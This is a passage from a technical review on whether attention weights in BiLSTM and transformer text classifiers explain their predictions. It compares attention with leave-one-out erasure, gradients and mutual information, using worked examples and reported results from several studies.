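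In an invented example, a BiLSTM classifier reads the two-word review "not dull" and puts an attention weight of 0.05 on "not" and 0.95 on "dull". Before weighting, the vector at "not" contributes 0 to the logit for "negative", and the vector at "dull" contributes −2 because it already reflects the negation. The logit is therefore −1.9, and the probability of a negative review is 0.13. Erasing the weight on "not" changes the logit by only −0.1. But if deleting the word itself raises the contribution at "dull" to 3, the probability rises to 0.95. The low weight on "not" accurately describes what the attention layer used, but it is very misleading about which words mattered.

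Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing explains the low correlations they found in BiLSTMs. The algebra supports this explanation but does not determine how large the extra terms are in a trained network.

### Gradients contain the attention weight

Gradient importance asks how fast the output changes as a word's input changes slightly. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights held fixed, because they want to know the effect of changing a word while the model pays it the amount of attention shown in the heatmap. With an encoder that doesn't mix words, word t then affects the output only through α_t v_t, and its gradient importance is

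g_t = p(1 − p) · α_t · |c_t|,

where c_t depends on word t alone. It equals v_t if the encoder is a projection without a constant term, followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. As p(1 − p) is the same for every word, the ranking by gradient is the ranking by α_t |c_t|. In "a dull film" these products are 0, 1.5 and 0.3, which gives the same order as attention and a tau of 1, where weight erasure gave 0.33.

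Because g_t has the attention weight α_t as a factor, some agreement between the two follows from arithmetic. If α_t and |c_t| are unrelated and their logarithms are normally distributed with equal spread, the logarithms of α_t and g_t have a correlation of 1/√2. For normal variables, tau is (2/π) times the arcsine of the correlation, or 0.5 in this case. If the attention weights vary twice as much as |c_t| on the logarithmic scale, tau is 0.70. Jain and Wallace's simple encoder produced average taus between 0.48 and 0.84, so much of that agreement could arise even in a model whose attention had nothing to do with which words carry evidence.

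In a model with a simple encoder, a word's attention weight scales its influence on the output. Weight-erasure scores contain the same factor, so the overlap is not a measurement error. But the high correlations for simple encoders are weak evidence that attention identifies the important words. With a BiLSTM, the gradient for word t sums its influence on every position's vector, each multiplied by that position's weight, so word t's own weight no longer scales the whole gradient.

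*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives the gradient when the attention weights are free to change. Its model is a single-layer transformer with several attention heads (attention mechanisms working in parallel), whose outputs it averages. The query comes from a special classification token, and there are no skip connections or further nonlinear layers. With only one layer, each position's vector still comes from one word and its position, so the words have not mixed. For one head, the gradient of the logit with respect to the word's embedding is

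α_t [A + (v_t − z) B],

where A and B are vectors that are the same for every word. A is the route through the word's own content and B the route through its attention weight. Holding attention fixed removes B and leaves α_t A, whose length ranks the words exactly as attention does. With B included, the gradient depends on v_t − z, as erasure does. The paper takes the factor α_t as a partial explanation for the correlations that others had measured, and warns that this may not hold in deeper models. It prefers gradients to raw attention because they also reflect the output layer, including the direction in which a word pushes.

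The paper also analyses a version of LIME that replaces words with a token for unknown words. For long texts with no repeated words, it finds that a word's LIME score is about 1.5 (α_t v_t − α°_t v°_t), where α°_t and v°_t are the weight and push of the unknown-word token at that position. This score compares the word with the replacement token, whereas deletion compares it with the average of the rest.

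This approximation omits a correction involving the average push, which can be as large as the terms the formula keeps. Without the correction, adding the same constant to every push, including the replacement's, changes the approximation unless the two weights are equal. LIME's actual scores stay the same because the output rises equally for all the altered texts. The paper nevertheless reports a good match with those scores, so the correction was probably small in its classifier.

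### How training links attention to a word's push

The formulas leave open whether a trained model gives large weights to words with strong pushes. If it does, the same words should head both rankings. Raising the score e_t slightly changes the logit at the rate

∂z/∂e_t = α_t (v_t − z),

which is the weight-erasure effect with the opposite sign and without the division by 1 − α_t. Training by gradient descent therefore raises the score of a word that pushes towards the correct label more strongly than the text's average, and by an amount close to its erasure effect.

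Sun and Lu follow this process over a whole training set. They assume a binary task, dot-product attention with a single trained query vector, and word embeddings that go straight into the attention layer. They also assume that the dataset is balanced and symmetric, and that each word is positive (appearing only in positive texts), negative (only in negative texts) or neutral (evenly in both). Under these assumptions, positive and negative words near the end of training tend to push the prediction strongly toward their own class and receive high attention scores, while neutral words do neither.

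The result depends on λ, the number by which the model divides the attention scores. Part of each update to a word's score depends on how closely the query vector happens to align with the output layer's vector, and this part dominates when λ is large. This part moves the scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions, so one of the two groups can end up with less attention than neutral words.

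Sun and Lu checked this on film reviews and newsgroup posts. With λ = 10, words tied to a label generally had higher attention scores than neutral words. With λ = 100, on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, positive words scored below neutral ones. All the scores were close to zero, so the classifier was nearly taking a plain average, and its words compensated by pushing the prediction more strongly. Accuracy hardly changed, at 82.2% with λ = 10 and 81.2% with λ = 100.

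Sun and Lu did not compute erasure scores, but the formula predicts that agreement with attention should be poor at λ = 100. The weights are then almost equal, so the distance |z − v_i| determines nearly the whole erasure ranking. Two classifiers with the same design and almost the same accuracy could therefore have very different values of tau because they differ in λ, a setting that researchers seldom discuss.

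Even with a well-chosen λ, agreement should be imperfect. A neutral word's push is near zero, which is far from the average in a clearly positive text, while a mildly positive word's push may almost equal that average. Erasure can then rank "a" above "film", as in the example. Attention weights also depend on the other words in the text. Sun and Lu found that the neutral word "progress" had a very large weight in the short text "is this progress", only because the other two words had even lower scores.

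### Making the hidden states less alike

If the encoder's vectors are all similar, their pushes are likely to be similar too, so every z − v_i is small and no erasure has much effect. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tested this explanation by changing the encoder. They measured similarity by *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of the hidden states in the text. In ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

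Two modified LSTMs reduce conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual architecture but adds a penalty on conicity during training, which lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Accuracy was mostly close to the ordinary LSTM's, but on questions about CNN news articles the Diversity LSTM scored 58.2%, compared with 63.1% for the ordinary LSTM.

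When Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states in order of attention, the decision flipped much sooner in the new models than in the ordinary LSTM on several datasets. Randomly shuffling the attention weights also changed the new models' output considerably, though it had often barely affected the ordinary LSTM's. The formula predicts both results when the pushes become more spread out.

Agreement with gradients also rose. The researchers used Pearson correlation, because they considered Kendall's tau misleading.

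| | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Quora paraphrases | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The correlation increased on 13 of 14 datasets, counting three synthetic question-answering tasks separately. SNLI was the exception, even though conicity there fell from 0.56 to 0.12.

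This is good evidence that the encoder, and not attention as such, causes much of the disagreement. It is less clear that similarity between hidden states is the reason. Only the component of each vector along θ affects the prediction, so vectors can have high conicity and still affect it very differently. The penalty also changed what the models attended to. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. The vectors may also have come to carry less information about neighbouring words. That alone would bring the gradient closer to having α_t as a factor, and so raise the correlation. Leave-one-out scores would have helped separate these explanations, but Mohankumar and colleagues compared attention only with gradients and integrated gradients, a variant that averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

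### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can produce the same head output if the text is long enough. The output is a weighted sum of one vector per token, and these vectors span at most d_v dimensions, where d_v is the size of the head's value vectors. In a text of more than d_v tokens, some of the vectors must be combinations of others, so the weights can change without changing the sum. The weights must also stay positive and add up to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom. With at least d_v + 2 tokens, there are infinitely many valid alternatives, except possibly when practically all the attention is on one token. In BERT-Base, where d_v is 64, this means 66 tokens.

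For the binary classifier, three words are enough for different attention weights to give the same prediction, because the prediction depends on a single number, z. In "a dull film", the weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) all give z = 1.8, although the second set puts no weight on "film" and the third puts the most there.

Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, its correlation with BERT's raw attention fell as the texts grew longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaked at the token that separates two text segments, but the peak disappeared in effective attention, so those large weights had no influence on the output. However, effective attention can be negative, so it is no longer a set of proportions. Naim and Asher propose a different projection,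 *efficient attention*, which is meant to make the weights unique while keeping them a probability distribution.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the proof leaves out how the model generates its weights. An attention head computes them from key and query vectors of limited size, so it may be unable to produce many of the alternative weights. The paper finds that whether the weights are unique depends heavily on the size of the key vectors.

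The proof concerns what one can infer from the output, whereas erasure starts from the weights that the model computed. Even where the proof applies, then, it does not imply that attention and erasure will disagree. With the weights (0, 0.4, 0.6), erasing "a", "dull" and "film" changes z by 0, −0.8 and +1.2, so attention and erasure rank the words identically. They also agree perfectly for (0.4, 0.6, 0). Only the original weights give a tau of 0.33, although all three sets produce the same prediction.

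## Correlations between attention and erasure scores in recurrent models

How well attention agrees with erasure in a trained BiLSTM depends on how much the encoder mixes information from different words, so it can't be determined from the formulas alone. Jain and Wallace measured the agreement on ten datasets, and later researchers repeated the comparison with other texts, forms of attention and statistics.

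### Jain and Wallace's procedure

Seven of the ten datasets are binary classification tasks. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, reduced to positive and negative sentences) and IMDB contain film reviews. The other five tasks are to decide whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction, whether a newsgroup post is about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), whether a news article covers business or world affairs (AG News), whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes, and whether a patient's anemia is acute or chronic. Two datasets test question answering. In one, the model fills a blank with a name from a CNN article, and in the other, bAbI, it answers questions about artificial stories by combining one, two or three sentences. The last dataset, SNLI, tests natural language inference.

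On each dataset Jain and Wallace trained a BiLSTM and, for contrast, an averaging encoder, which reads each word separately. They then took every test text through four steps:

1. Run the model, and record the attention weights and the output.
2. Compute a gradient score for each word, keeping the attention weights fixed at their values from step 1.
3. Delete each word in turn and compute its leave-one-out score.
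4. Compute Kendall's tau between the attention weights and the gradient scores, and between the attention weights and the leave-one-out scores.

The gradient score in step 2 is closely related to erasure. Each word is input as a row of zeros with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary, and the score is the absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to that 1. The derivative equals the dot product of the word's vector and the gradient at that vector, which is a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the vector were zero. However, only the leave-one-out score includes a word's influence on the attention weights. Jain and Wallace report that the two scores give comparable results.

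### Weak correlations in the BiLSTM

The table gives the average tau for six of the datasets. Slashes separate the classes, with the negative class (or baseball) first.

| | Words per text | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Share significant | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 47% / 47% | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 99% / 98% | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
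| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 28% / 51% | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 100% / 100% | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.16 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.44 / 0.43 / 0.44 | 60% / 59% / 61% | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

On the remaining datasets, the average leave-one-out tau lies between 0.11 and 0.44. Even at 0.44, attention and leave-one-out rank 28% of word pairs in opposite orders. For posts about baseball, the average is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the values are roughly normally distributed, tau is negative for more than a third of these posts, which means the two methods disagree on the order of slightly more than half of the word pairs.

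The averaging encoder does much better, as expected from the formulas. Its figures for question answering mean little, though, because a model's attention can agree closely with its gradients even when the model is bad at the task. The encoder's highest tau, 0.84, comes from the bAbI task that requires two sentences. The BiLSTM answers only 48% of those questions correctly, and Jain and Wallace report that the simpler encoders are much worse at question answering.

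Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is better where a few words reliably indicate the positive class, citing the drug-reaction tweets and the diabetes records as examples. The tweets fit this explanation, with a leave-one-out tau of 0.40 in the positive class and 0.29 in the negative, but in the diabetes records the tau is lower for patients with diabetes (0.38) than for those without (0.44). However, tau is a poor test of this idea, because a few decisive words can hardly affect it in a record of 1,858 words.

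### Significance mostly reflects text length

IMDB reviews have a slightly lower average tau than SST sentences, yet the correlation is significant in nearly all of the reviews and in fewer than half of the sentences. The reason is that reviews are longer. If two rankings of n words are unrelated, tau varies around zero with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ).

To be significant at the 5% level, Kendall's tau has to be about two standard deviations from the zero expected for unrelated rankings. For a sentence of 19 words the threshold is 0.33, almost exactly the average tau on SST, so about half of the sentences reach significance. The threshold is 0.10 for a review of 179 words and only 0.03 for a diabetes record of average length. Jain and Wallace note in their results caption that significance depends largely on length.

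### Whether unimportant words explain the low correlations

Unimportant words in random order lower tau, and the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two measures agree perfectly on the top k of n words and order the rest at random. The expected tau is

1 − (n − k)(n − k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With 19 words, perfect agreement on the top three gives a tau of 0.30 and on the top four 0.39, and SST's averages lie between these values. With 115 words, perfect agreement on the top three gives 0.05, the same as the reported value for baseball posts. These reported correlations are therefore compatible with either near-perfect agreement on the most important words or weak agreement throughout the text. For the diabetes records, a tau of 0.44 would require perfect agreement on about 470 words, so agreement must extend well beyond the top few.

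Jain and Wallace doubt that noise of this kind explains their results. They argue that unimportant words should also disturb the correlation between leave-one-out scores and gradients. Yet in the BiLSTM, this correlation is higher than the one between leave-one-out scores and attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI the only exception. They also point out that attention correlates much more strongly with leave-one-out scores in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM on the same texts, by about 0.375 on average.

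These comparisons don't settle the matter, because the order of unimportant words is probably more random for some pairs of measures than for others. The gradient score estimates the effect of zeroing a word's vector, so it should correlate somewhat with leave-one-out even among words with tiny effects. In the averaging encoder, neutral words all have pushes near zero, so they are about equally far from the text's average push, and erasure ranks them by their attention weights. In a BiLSTM, deleting a word also changes the vectors of other words, which can easily scramble the order of words whose own effects are small. Attention could then agree with leave-one-out about the important words and still have a low tau, as Jain and Wallace concede.

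Pearson correlation gives some idea of how much this matters, because it depends mostly on the words with large scores. Mohankumar and colleagues used it with an LSTM for this reason, and so did Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), who retrained Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM in *Attention Meets Perturbations*. Both studies compared attention with gradients, not leave-one-out scores.

| | Tau, Jain and Wallace | Pearson, Mohankumar and colleagues | Pearson, Kitada and Iyatomi |
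|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| SNLI | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Pearson correlations are usually higher than tau for the same data, which explains part of the gap. If the variables were normally distributed, Kitada and Iyatomi's 0.65 on SST would correspond to a tau of 0.45, not far above Jain and Wallace's figures. But their 0.89 on 20 Newsgroups would correspond to 0.70, and their 0.77 on CNN to 0.55, while Jain and Wallace found about 0.1 and 0.20. The conversion is rough because attention weights are far from normally distributed, and a single word that dominates both measures can bring the Pearson correlation close to 1, but the difference on 20 Newsgroups is still too large to dismiss. Tau probably understates agreement about the most important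 words, especially in longer texts with few relevant words. How far this applies to erasure is unknown, because none of these studies compares the top few words under attention with the top few under leave-one-out.

Kitada and Iyatomi also found that the correlation between attention and gradients depends on how the model is trained. Adding random noise to the attention scores during training on SST raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false positives against false negatives) from 79.3% to 81.9%, but lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.65 to 0.53. With the same architecture, a form of adversarial training, which adds small changes chosen to increase the model's error, gave a similar F1 score of 82.2% but a correlation of 0.88.

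Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation study, and one of their own results helps to interpret it. When they trained classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value, F1 on 20 Newsgroups fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. If a classifier does almost as well with equal weights, the order of its learned weights may well be fairly arbitrary, which would help explain why tau is so low on this dataset. This cannot be the whole explanation, because equal weights lowered F1 even less on AG News (from 0.964 to 0.960), where the leave-one-out tau is higher, at 0.35 for one class and 0.32 for the other.

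### Clinical notes and log-odds weights

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the gradient comparison on hospital records. From intensive care notes, their models predicted readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and which of 25 conditions a patient had (phenotyping). From the records of hip or knee surgery patients, they predicted readmission for complications. The average taus between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the averaging encoder. Every correlation was significant, but the notes average between about 2,600 and 3,900 words, and at that length even a tau below 0.03 would be significant. The paper reports no leave-one-out scores.

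Its new experiment replaces the attention weights with weights from a simpler model. Jain and colleagues first fitted a logistic regression to the word counts of the notes, which gives each word in the vocabulary a coefficient, the amount by which the word changes the log-odds of the outcome. For each note, they applied a softmax to the absolute values of its words' coefficients to get weights that sum to 1. They put these weights into an already trained BiLSTM at test time, and in a separate experiment used them throughout training in place of learned attention. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

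| | No attention | Learned attention | Log-odds at test time | Log-odds in training | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Phenotyping | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

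Attention clearly helps the BiLSTM, but models trained with log-odds weights do about as well as those with learned attention, even though the two sets of weights often differ considerably. The results at test time are less clear. Jain and colleagues describe the loss in performance as insignificant on most datasets, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when positive cases are rare, falls from 0.58 to 0.48 for phenotyping and from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year. The apparent gain for knee surgery comes from a test set with only 48 complications.

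This substitution shows that a model's good performance doesn't imply that its learned weights have found the uniquely relevant words. In long notes that mention a condition many times, several sets of weights can presumably capture the same evidence. The substitution does not show which words the BiLSTM relied on, because the log-odds coefficients describe the logistic regression. The area under the curve doesn't show this either, since it measures how well a model ranks patients overall and can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

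### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every word some weight, even irrelevant ones, so forcing most weights to zero might improve attention's agreement with erasure. Meister and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which converts the attention scores to the nearest set of nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For the review "a dull but moving film", with attention scores of 0, 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 1, softmax gives "moving" a weight of 0.49 and spreads the rest over the other four words. Sparsemax gives "moving" 0.75, "dull" 0.25 and the other three words exactly zero.

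Meister and colleagues trained BiLSTMs on three of Jain and Wallace's datasets and computed leave-one-out scores for both the input words and the hidden states that the attention layer averages. The table gives the average tau between each set of scores and the attention weights.

| | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
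| 20 Newsgroups | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| SST | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

With softmax, the correlations for words are close to Jain and Wallace's. The correlations for hidden states are much higher, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the encoder causes the lower correlations for words. Attention indicates fairly well which hidden states matter in these BiLSTMs, but a hidden state is not a proxy for the word at its position. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words of a text influence each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (only one word has any influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The averages for the softmax BiLSTMs were 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST.

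Making attention sparser did not consistently raise its correlation with word importance. Meister and colleagues found that the correlation fell on IMDB, rose on 20 Newsgroups and hardly changed on SST. They conclude that sparsity may make attention less faithful, but the results do not show a general decline. Part of the fall on IMDB may also come from their version of Kendall's tau, which adjusts for ties by dividing by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. If attention gives nonzero weight to only 20 of 179 words and leave-one-out has no ties, this tau cannot exceed 0.46, however well the two agree. For hidden states, ties raise the correlation instead. Removing a state with zero weight changes nothing, so attention and erasure tie the same states at the bottom, which by itself produces much of the increase to 0.98 or 0.99.

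Another of their arguments is that word importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. But the correlations they report between the sparsity parameter and the spread of gradient importance are negative (−0.935 for the BiLSTM on IMDB). Since a larger parameter means sparser attention, these correlations, taken at face value, mean that importance becomes more concentrated.

The choice of reference mattered much more in a small Transformer with two layers and one attention head. With softmax on IMDB, attention had a tau of 0.67 with the words' gradients but only 0.20 with their leave-one-out scores.

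### Information in the hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether attention favours the hidden states that carry the most information about the output. They measured this with mutual information,

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) ln [ p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y)) ],

which is zero if knowing the hidden state h does not help predict the output y, and grows as h becomes more informative.

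Estimating mutual information requires many examples, so they pooled hidden states across texts by attention rank. They collected the state with the highest attention weight from every test text, then did the same for the second-highest, and so on. Within each rank, they grouped the states into 50 to 200 clusters and estimated the mutual information between the cluster and the model's output. They then compared each rank's average attention with its mutual information, using a weighted Kendall correlation that penalises errors near the top more heavily, so unimportant positions have less influence.

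The correlations were far higher than Jain and Wallace's. They averaged 0.80 across all datasets and encoders for additive attention, 0.74 for a version with more layers in the scoring function, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. The BiLSTM with additive attention, the combination used for Jain and Wallace's main results, averaged 0.92.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attention layer learns this ordering or the encoder moves information to positions that already have high weights. When they froze a BiLSTM's hidden states and retrained only the attention layer, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. When they froze the attention scores and retrained the rest, the correlation fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 (SNLI) and 1.70 (the bAbI task that requires one sentence). This is good evidence that additive attention learns to find informative states.

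The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence about individual predictions. Averaging over all the texts at each rank removes most of the variation between them, so the correlation could be this high even if the rankings were poor in many individual texts. Jain and Wallace instead compute tau within each text. Mutual information also measures what a state contains, not whether the model uses it. In a BiLSTM, several states may contain the same decisive information while the output depends mainly on one of them, and only an intervention such as erasure could distinguish that state from the others.

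The ordering was less reliable when the attention weights were close together. Wen and colleagues found that the models with low correlations had more uniform weights. They therefore replaced the softmax with Gumbel-softmax, a randomised variant that they set to produce more uneven weights. The correlation rose, or stayed at its original value near 1, in 85 of 99 combinations of model and dataset. This is a reason to distrust the order of words with similar weights, which is also hard to see in a heatmap.

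Wen and colleagues state that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states, not to the input words. Their correlation of 0.92 therefore doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace's low correlations for the same kind of model.

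## Setting attention weights to zero and measuring the change in output

Rank correlations compare the order of positions, but they don't show how much the output depends on the positions with the most attention. Serrano and Smith measured this in trained classifiers by setting one or more attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest, running the output layer again and recording the change in output.

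### What the test asks of attention

Serrano and Smith treat an attention heatmap as a ranking of the encoder's vectors, so vectors with more attention should matter more to the output. This is an easier test than agreement with leave-one-out scores, which also depend on the encoder. A model could therefore pass even if its heatmap is misleading about which words matter. Failing this test is more serious than disagreeing with leave-one-out scores, because it means that attention misranks even the vectors it multiplies.

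Rescaling, which keeps the averaged vector from shrinking, affects the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) but has little effect on decision flips. If the output layer is linear and has no constant terms, rescaling multiplies every class's logit by the same positive number, so the same class still has the highest logit.

### The 24 classifiers

| | Task | Classes | Words per text | Sentences per text | Test texts |
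|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | Rating | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon | Rating | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | Rating | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

Half of the models are hierarchical, like the network of Yang and colleagues, with attention first over words and then over sentences. Serrano and Smith test only the final attention layer, so each erasure in these models removes a whole sentence. The other models are flat, with one attention layer over all the words.

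Each design has three versions. The first uses a recurrent encoder, which reads the full sequence in both directions. The second uses a convolutional encoder, which combines each word with at most two neighbours on either side. The third has no encoder and applies attention directly to word embeddings, although the hierarchical design still combines the words of a sentence before the final layer. Two designs, three versions of each and four datasets make 24 models.

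The IMDB task here is to predict a rating from 1 to 10, which is much harder than Jain and Wallace's binary version. Accuracy is between 45% and 50%, compared with 72% to 76% on Yahoo Answers. A decision flip may also mean little, because a change from 8 to 9 counts as much as a change from 1 to 10.

### Erasing the largest weight

In the single-weight test, Serrano and Smith erased the position with the highest attention weight and, separately, a randomly chosen position in the same text. They measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the original output and the output after each erasure, then subtracted the random position's JSD from the highest-weighted position's. If the highest-weighted position is the most important, the difference should be positive.

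The difference was positive in the vast majority of texts. Where it was negative, it was usually close to zero, and the two attention weights tended to be similar. However, many of the positive differences were also close to zero, even when the weights differed by 0.4. The differences rose noticeably only when one position had nearly all the attention. The rise began slightly earlier in models whose encoders mixed less context.

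The erasure-effect formula predicts a curve of roughly this shape. Because the JSD grows with the square of small changes, erasing a weight of 0.2 produces only about a sixteenth of the JSD that erasing a weight of 0.8 does, when the two positions' pushes differ equally from the rest of the text. The many values near zero show that a large weight does not guarantee a large effect, but they are weaker evidence against the ranking than they appear.

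Decision flips are easier to interpret. The table gives the percentage of texts with each outcome for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders. Each of the two erasures starts from the intact text.

| | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither erasure flips the decision | 89.6 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Only the top weight does | 8.7 | 12.2 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Only the random weight does | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
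| Each does | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

When erasing either the top weight or a random weight flips the decision, but not both, the top weight is responsible in 74% of cases on Amazon and 90% on IMDB, with the other datasets in between. Attention is clearly better than chance. In the flat models, erasing the random weight alone almost never flips a decision, but this comparison is too easy to prove much, because a random word in a 395-word review has an average weight of about 0.0025.

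Serrano and Smith were more surprised by how rarely either erasure mattered, especially since these models usually attend to ten or fewer sentences. They attributed this partly to redundant evidence. For example, several sentences of a question may be about sports, with any one of them enough to classify it. A single-weight test can't distinguish this case from one in which the model attends to an irrelevant sentence.

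### Rankings that use the gradient

Serrano and Smith also ranked the positions in two other ways to find out whether different positions would have done better. One ranking uses the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the other multiplies that gradient by the weight.

Their output layer is linear, so it is possible to work out what these rankings contain. Write v_t,k for position t's push towards class k, p_k for the probability of class k, and c for the predicted class. If each weight can vary freely, the gradient is

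∂p_c/∂α_t = p_c Σ_k p_k (v_t,c − v_t,k).

This measures how strongly the position favours the predicted class over its rivals, and it can be negative. Multiplying it by α_t gives an estimate of how much the position contributes to the predicted class's lead. Attention weights don't indicate whether a position supports or opposes the decision, so erasing in order of attention removes both kinds of position.

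For example, suppose a classifier calls "dull but moving film" positive. The words' attention weights are 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15, and their pushes towards "positive" are −1, 0, 3 and −0.5. Their contributions are −0.4, 0, 1.05 and −0.075, which sum to 0.575. Ranking the words by attention puts "dull" first, but erasing it makes the prediction more positive, and the decision flips only when "moving" is erased too. Ranking them by the product of gradient and attention puts "moving" first, and erasing that one word flips the decision.

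Serrano and Smith's appendix reports, for each ranking, how often zeroing only the top-ranked attention weight changes the model's decision. The table gives these percentages, averaged over the four datasets.

| | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, recurrent | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Flat, recurrent | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Hierarchical, convolutional | 14 | 18 | 21 |
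| Flat, convolutional | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Hierarchical, no encoder | 32 | 37 | 43 |
| Flat, no encoder | 19 | 11 | 32 |

The product outperforms attention in all 24 models. In the flat convolutional model on Amazon, erasing the product's top-ranked position flips the decision in 35.4% of texts, compared with 8.1% for attention's. So in at least 27% of those reviews, erasing a single word was enough to flip the decision, but attention ranked a different word first. Redundant evidence therefore can't explain why erasing attention's top choice left the decision unchanged in these reviews.

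The results for the gradient are more mixed. According to the appendix, the gradient's top-ranked position flips fewer decisions than attention's in 14 of the 24 models, but the percentages there show fewer in 10 models and more in 14. In the flat models without an encoder, attention's top-ranked position flips more decisions on all four datasets.

### Erasing until the decision flips

The multi-weight test accounts for redundancy between positions by erasing them from the top of a ranking until the model's decision flips. Serrano and Smith compare the fraction of positions they had to erase when they ranked them by attention weight, by gradient, by the product of the two, or randomly.

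In the 16 models with an encoder, removing weights in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but frequently much later than ordering them by the gradient or the product. For ten of these models, the gradient found a smaller set than attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. These counts don't show how much smaller the sets were. The sets found with the gradient and the product also contained less of the original attention than those found with attention, by about 0.25 or more in most models. The rankings therefore disagree about positions with substantial weights, not just the many tiny ones.

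In models without an encoder, decisions flipped after far fewer erasures, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by the gradient, or better. Ranking by their product was still often the most efficient. *Reading Why* (2026), a later comparison on a transformer with ordinary softmax attention, also found that a version of the product gave the best ranking apart from trying every deletion.

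A smaller flipping set proves that attention did not find the minimum for that text, but not that the winning ranking did. Serrano and Smith considered the true minimum too expensive to compute, but with a linear output layer it is easy to find. Position t adds

α_t (v_t,c − v_t,k)

to the predicted class's lead over a rival class k. The decision flips once the remaining contributions to one of these leads add up to less than zero, and rescaling can't change the sign of a sum. For each rival, the smallest flipping set therefore consists of the largest contributions, erased in order. Repeating this for the four or nine rivals and keeping the smallest set gives the exact minimum. If the output layer has constant terms, adding their difference to v_t,c − v_t,k takes care of them.

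With two classes and no constant terms, the product ranking is exactly this order. With more classes, it averages the contributions over all the rival classes, weighted by probability, and should be close to the best order when one rival has most of the remaining probability. The product therefore nearly measures what the test measures, so its success is unsurprising. Attention could do worse than the product on this test and still indicate reasonably well where the strongest evidence for and against the decision lies.

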